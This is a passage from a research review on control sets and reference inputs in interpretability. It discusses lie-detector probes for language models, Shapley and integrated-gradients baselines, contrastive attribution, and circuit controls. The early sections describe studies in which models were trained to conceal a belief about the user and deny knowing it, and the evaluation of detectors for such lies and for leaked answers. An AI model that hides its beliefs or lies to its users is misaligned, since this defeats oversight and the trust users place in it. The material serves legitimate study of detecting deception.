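and keeps the highest value. The questions normally require facts from more than one document, so an ordinary source tends to cover only part of the question. The detector's AUROC was 0.944 (95% interval 0.895 to 0.980), while simple string matching scored 0.509. String matching probably fails because a model that earns its answer has usually read a document containing it as well. The detector also scored 0.929 when the controls were the 52 successes with a wrong answer planted, so it was not just noticing that someone had added a sentence.

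The two groups are still not perfectly matched. All 35 leaked successes come from questions the model failed without help, which are probably harder than the 55 it could answer. Some of the 35 may also have had a cause other than the leak, since the model answered 11 of the 80 failed questions correctly even when the planted answer was wrong. The altered document may have helped by changing how the model searched.

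A detector that passes such a test may still detect only one way of reaching the outcome. Luo and Peng repeated the experiment with the leak split between two documents, neither of which was enough alone. Models still scored higher with the correct answer planted than with a wrong one, but the detector's AUROC fell to 0.376 for Llama and 0.142 for a Qwen model.

### When matched outputs are worth the cost

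Same-output cases can be hard to find. In the dataset that Al Zami and colleagues used, the score of 0.916 for checking whether a reply is a denial implies that only about 7% of honest replies were denials. Honest mistakes are also rare on questions that a model finds easy, and using harder questions lets the probe detect difficulty instead. Keeping only denials can also introduce collider bias, because pressure and ignorance can both lead to a denial and so may become correlated among the replies that remain.

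Researchers can sometimes create the controls by asking the model a different question. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user is female or male and to deny knowing it. As controls, they asked the models whether they knew the user's age or hair colour, to which "no" is an honest answer. They checked for the hidden belief by reading the models' written reasoning, where the belief appears openly.

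That check also restricts the test to lies that some method can already detect, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues point out. Another language model that read the reasoning achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and honest replies) of 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these trained lies.

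Whether controls with the same output are worth the effort depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will be one useful tool among several. The strong hope requires these controls, because a probe that detects only falsehood gives no evidence about belief. For the weak hope, a correlate of lying may be enough. A company that wants to flag false answers for human review doesn't need to know whether the model lied or made a mistake. It should test its probe on ordinary traffic, including true answers, because that is where it will use the probe.

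## Which reference inputs should an attribution method use?

An attribution method uses a reference input as a built-in control. It takes the difference between a model's output on an input and its output on the reference, and divides that difference among the input's features (its parts, such as a word or an applicant's income). Changing the reference can change the total to be divided, and the scores then describe a different comparison.

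### Two ways to divide the difference

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the reference *r* to the input *x* and adds up each feature's effect along the way. The score for feature *i* is

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*r* + α(*x* − *r*))/∂*xᵢ* dα,

where *f* is the model's output and the integral is the average slope along the line. *EAP-GP* (2025) calls the choice of reference an active research topic.

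Shapley values come from game theory. The features join one at a time in random order, and those that have not yet joined keep their reference values. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, write this for a whole distribution *D* of references:

φ*ᵢ* = (1/*M*) Σ*ₛ* [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*M* − 1, |*S*|)

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x* on *S*, *r* elsewhere)] − E[*f*(*r*)], with *r* drawn from *D*.

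*M* is the number of features, *S* runs over the sets that leave out *i*, and *C* is the number of sets of the same size as *S*. The result equals the average of the scores computed separately against each reference.

For a linear model with independent features, both methods give each feature its weight times (its value minus the reference average).

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a lender scores applicants as 2 × income + history and approves those with at least 10. Half of past applicants had an income of 1 and half had 5. In each group, a third had a history of 2, a third had 4 and a third had 6. The lender therefore approved everyone with an income of 5 and rejected everyone with an income of 1. A new applicant with an income of 3 and a history of 2 scores 8 and is rejected.

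| Reference | Average income, history | Average score | Income's share | History's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 3, 4 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Approved applicants | 5, 4 | 14 | −4 | −2 |
| Rejected applicants | 1, 4 | 6 | +4 | −2 |
| Most similar approved applicants | 5, 2 | 12 | −4 | 0 |
| Rejected applicants with the same score | 1, 6 | 8 | +4 | −4 |

In each row, the two shares add up to 8 minus the average score.

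The approved applicants are the right reference for explaining why the lender rejected this applicant rather than approving them. With that reference, the main reason is income. The rejected applicants are an outcome-conditioned control set, and comparing this applicant with them shows that the rejection is unusual because the applicant earns more than the others but has a worse history. With the same-score reference, there is no difference in score to explain, so the shares show only that the applicant reached 8 through a different combination of inputs.

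Income gets an attribution of zero when the reference inputs include all applicants, even though it has the larger weight. The applicant's income is average, so the −4 relative to approved applicants cancels the +4 relative to rejected ones.

None of these rows shows what would get the loan approved. The applicant is 2 points short, and raising history to 4 would be enough, even though history's share is zero when the most similar approved applicants are the reference.

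### The case for contrastive references

Merrick and Taly argue that a researcher should ask a contrastive question before picking references to fit it. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research that people explain things to each other contrastively.

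Their main example is a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, which was high enough to be rejected under a rule that accepts 15% of applications.

| Feature | Share against all applicants | Share against accepted applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
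| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first with either reference, but three features that seemed irrelevant in the first column contribute in the second. They probably seemed irrelevant because 85% of all applicants were themselves rejected. Shapley scores average over references, so we can calculate from the two columns that scores against rejected applicants alone would differ from the first column by about 0.01 at most. Using all applicants as a supposedly neutral reference was therefore close to conditioning on rejection.

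Averages can also hide large effects, as they did for income in the invented example. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals, the average share was 3 for the hour of the day and 47 for temperature, yet the hour had the largest share in over 60% of the comparisons with single references. Small samples of references also add noise. With 100 references, the 95% interval for the hour's share ran from −36 to 15. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread before relying on the mean, or clustering the references that give similar scores.

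Irrelevant references cause a different problem. When Merrick and Taly drew reference values uniformly from the whole possible range, almost all of the attribution for a model's prediction of one person's earnings went to capital gains. That person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but nearly every uniform draw included some.

The average accepted applicant may also be very unlike the person asking. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) therefore use the 100 most similar people who received the opposite decision from the model. They simulated users who changed only their highest-scoring features until the decision flipped, and measured how far each user had to move. On all three datasets, similar people were better references than the full training set, people with the other true label, or everyone with the other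 decision. But some of the advantage may come from better advice on whether to raise or lower each feature instead of better scores, because their own method based that advice on the similar people, while the others used overall correlations.

### Does the reference build in the decision rule?

One objection to choosing references by the model's decision is that the explanation then depends on the rule it is meant to explain. In the loan example, if the lender raises the threshold from 10 to 16 but keeps the scoring formula, only applicants with income 5 and history 6 pass. With these applicants as references, history's share doubles from −2 to −4, equal to income's, although its weight is still 1.

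This is the right answer to the applicant's question, because everyone who now gets a loan has an excellent history and the applicant does not. The same change would mislead a researcher studying how the model computes its score, who might conclude that history now affects the score more. That researcher should keep the references fixed when comparing models or thresholds.

Choosing references by actual outcomes, such as whether people repaid, avoids depending on the model's own decision. But a lender sees repayment only for loans that somebody granted, so those labels may reflect an earlier decision rule.

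The objection is also limited, because Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero whatever the reference distribution. Choosing approved or rejected applicants as the reference can therefore change the size and sign of a share only for features that affect the output. This guarantee depends on how the method fills in missing features.

### Conditional and interventional scores

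The formula above is interventional because it fixes the features in *S* at the applicant's values and draws the rest from the references, whether or not those references share the fixed values. A conditional method draws the rest only from cases that share them. Conditioning on features in this way is separate from conditioning on the outcome.

An example from Merrick and Taly shows how the interventional and conditional methods differ. A model recommends all men and no women for a removals job, regardless of how well they lift. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average output is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to explain for a man who lifts well. The interventional method attributes all of it to sex. Under the conditional method, learning that the applicant lifts well raises the expected output to 1, because every good lifter in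 the data is a man. Sex and lifting ability then get 0.05 each, so the biased model appears to use lifting ability, a legitimate criterion.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) regards the conditional version as a misconception. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes that the creators of SHAP, a popular Shapley method, define their scores conditionally but in practice approximate them with the interventional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), interventional scores suit debugging and discovering mechanisms, while conditional scores suit questions about what predicts the output in the observed data. The two agree only when the features are independent, so papers should specify which they compute.

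The interventional version is the better default for a mechanistic explanation, since the removals model does not use lifting. However, it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a woman who lifts well in this example. As with patched activations, the model's behaviour there may be unrepresentative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a variant that restricts the calculation to realistic combinations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another alternative that also credits a feature for effects that pass through other features.

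Conditional scores are especially risky when references are chosen by outcome. For example, selecting only approved applicants can make independent features look related, which can lead a conditional method to credit a feature the model ignores.

### Contrasting one word with another

With a language model, a researcher can also contrast outputs. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution often gives the most credit to the last word, "from", which helps explain why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next but not why that verb is "barking". Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", while asking why it chose "barking" instead of "walking" highlights "stop".

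One version of their method erases each word in turn:

score = (drop in the model's output for "barking") − (drop in its output for "crying").

Both terms use the same reference input, a prompt with one word blanked out. Only the output being explained differs, so a researcher has to report the alternative word as well as the reference input.

Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students to predict which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Making the explanations contrastive raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% for a gradient method and from 63.1% to 64.6% for erasure. These gains were statistically significant but small, and the students still did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong (52.25% with either contrastive method).

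Finding a suitable alternative is harder in realistic failures. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong token in each failed response and a replacement that would lead to a correct one. In one case, the prompt banned commas, but a small Qwen model wrote one. With "and" as the alternative, the scores showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had little effect against the comma. In a larger model, that word had a clear effect against it.

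Only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair of tokens. On all but the coding benchmark, the most common reason for exclusion was that no replacement led to a correct response. The results describe failures that one token could repair, and may not apply to failures with deeper causes. Within that group, the scores were fairly stable. When Tan and colleagues tried other plausible replacements in 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same.

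An attribution method can also contrast the model's own answers. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits but 6.8% in Italian. The usual method would contrast the correct answers to two prompts, such as 66 for 44 + 22 and 22 for 44 − 22. If a model answers 64 and 20, that contrast finds the components that would favour the correct answer instead of those that produced the model's answer. De Varda and colleagues therefore contrasted the two answers each model gave, excluding pairs where the two were identical.

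This let them study failures too. For each model, they took the 1% of MLP units with the highest scores on sums written in digits as its circuit. On sums written in English, correct answers relied on this circuit significantly more than wrong answers did in 12 of the 13 models. But circuits found on digit sums that the models couldn't solve did not predict success in other formats. They therefore needed sums the models solved to find the circuit, and also sums the models got wrong to test whether relying on it was associated with success.

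### How the reference changes a circuit's scores

Most circuit searches use attribution to avoid patching thousands of connections one by one. Edge attribution patching, as *MIB* (2025) defines it, estimates the effect of a connection as

(activation on the prompt − activation on the reference prompt) × slope of the output at the prompt.

A score based on the slope can miss an effect. Suppose an activation *a* affects the output through min(*a*, 1), which is flat once *a* reaches 1. If *a* is 3 on the prompt and 0 on the reference, replacing it lowers the output by 1, but the score is zero because the slope at 3 is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the integrated-gradients version avoids this by averaging slopes between the two prompts. Here the average slope is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the correct effect of 1. If *a* were 2 on the reference, the correct effect would be zero, because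 both values give the same output, so the choice of reference still matters even with a better approximation.

The reference often has to suit the task. For sums, de Varda and colleagues used the same problem with its plus and minus signs swapped, so components that respond to the signs tend to score higher than those that only represent the numbers. Differences between the circuits for two tasks may therefore come from the references as well as the tasks.

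In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used two references for the same subject-verb agreement task. One was a matched prompt, such as "The parent" for "The parents", and the other set activations to zero. They report that their main findings hold with both, including that individual MLP neurons give much smaller circuits than MLP outputs do.

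Despite that agreement, the two references can pick different neurons. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 after both "The parents" and "The parent", and each unit of activation raises "are" over "is" by 1. Its score is 0 against the matched prompt and 5 against zero. As in the earlier example of Merkel and Biden, comparing against the matched prompt removes whatever both prompts share, so it is the right reference for a claim about how the model detects plurals.

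For medical models, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) similarly uses a version of the patient's data without the disease as the reference. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by *xᵢ* − *rᵢ*, so anything the disease left unchanged gets a score of zero. The scores got gradually worse as the reference moved from this ideal to generated approximations and then to all zeros. The paper also used the ideal reference to define what counted as a perfect score, so part of this result follows from that definition.

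### Random feature sets for attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how much each of a model's features (recognisable internal units) contributes to later features and to the output. The graph for a short prompt can contain thousands of features, so researchers group and label them. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automated this step and tested the labels by swapping features. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed the features labelled Dallas, Texas and Austin, amplified those for another state, and checked whether the model named that state's capital.

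The labelled groups were compared with two kinds of control. Random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups, but drawn from outside them. Influence-matched sets contained the features with the highest attribution scores, up to the same total influence as the labelled groups. All three methods included a search for the best strength.

| Swap | Labelled groups | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
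| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The influence-matched sets are the more useful control because random features from outside the labelled groups had little chance of producing a specific capital. The low success rates of the matched sets show that a high attribution score alone does not make a feature useful for the swap.

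The result depends on defining the outcome as the new answer. In three of the four domains, random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. If Birardi and Paulo had measured only whether the original answer became less likely, the labels would have seemed no better than chance.

Neither control is outcome-conditioned, and the random sets succeeded on only about 17 of the 2,450 pairs of states. The closest to one that is outcome-conditioned is a group of features that people labelled by hand for the Dallas prompt. With Dallas as the target, amplifying these features changed the answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states, compared with 40 for the automatic groups, 6 for the influence-matched sets and none for the random sets. The swaps therefore support the hand-made and automatic labels about equally. Choosing between them would require checking which features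 they share and whether the unshared ones matter.
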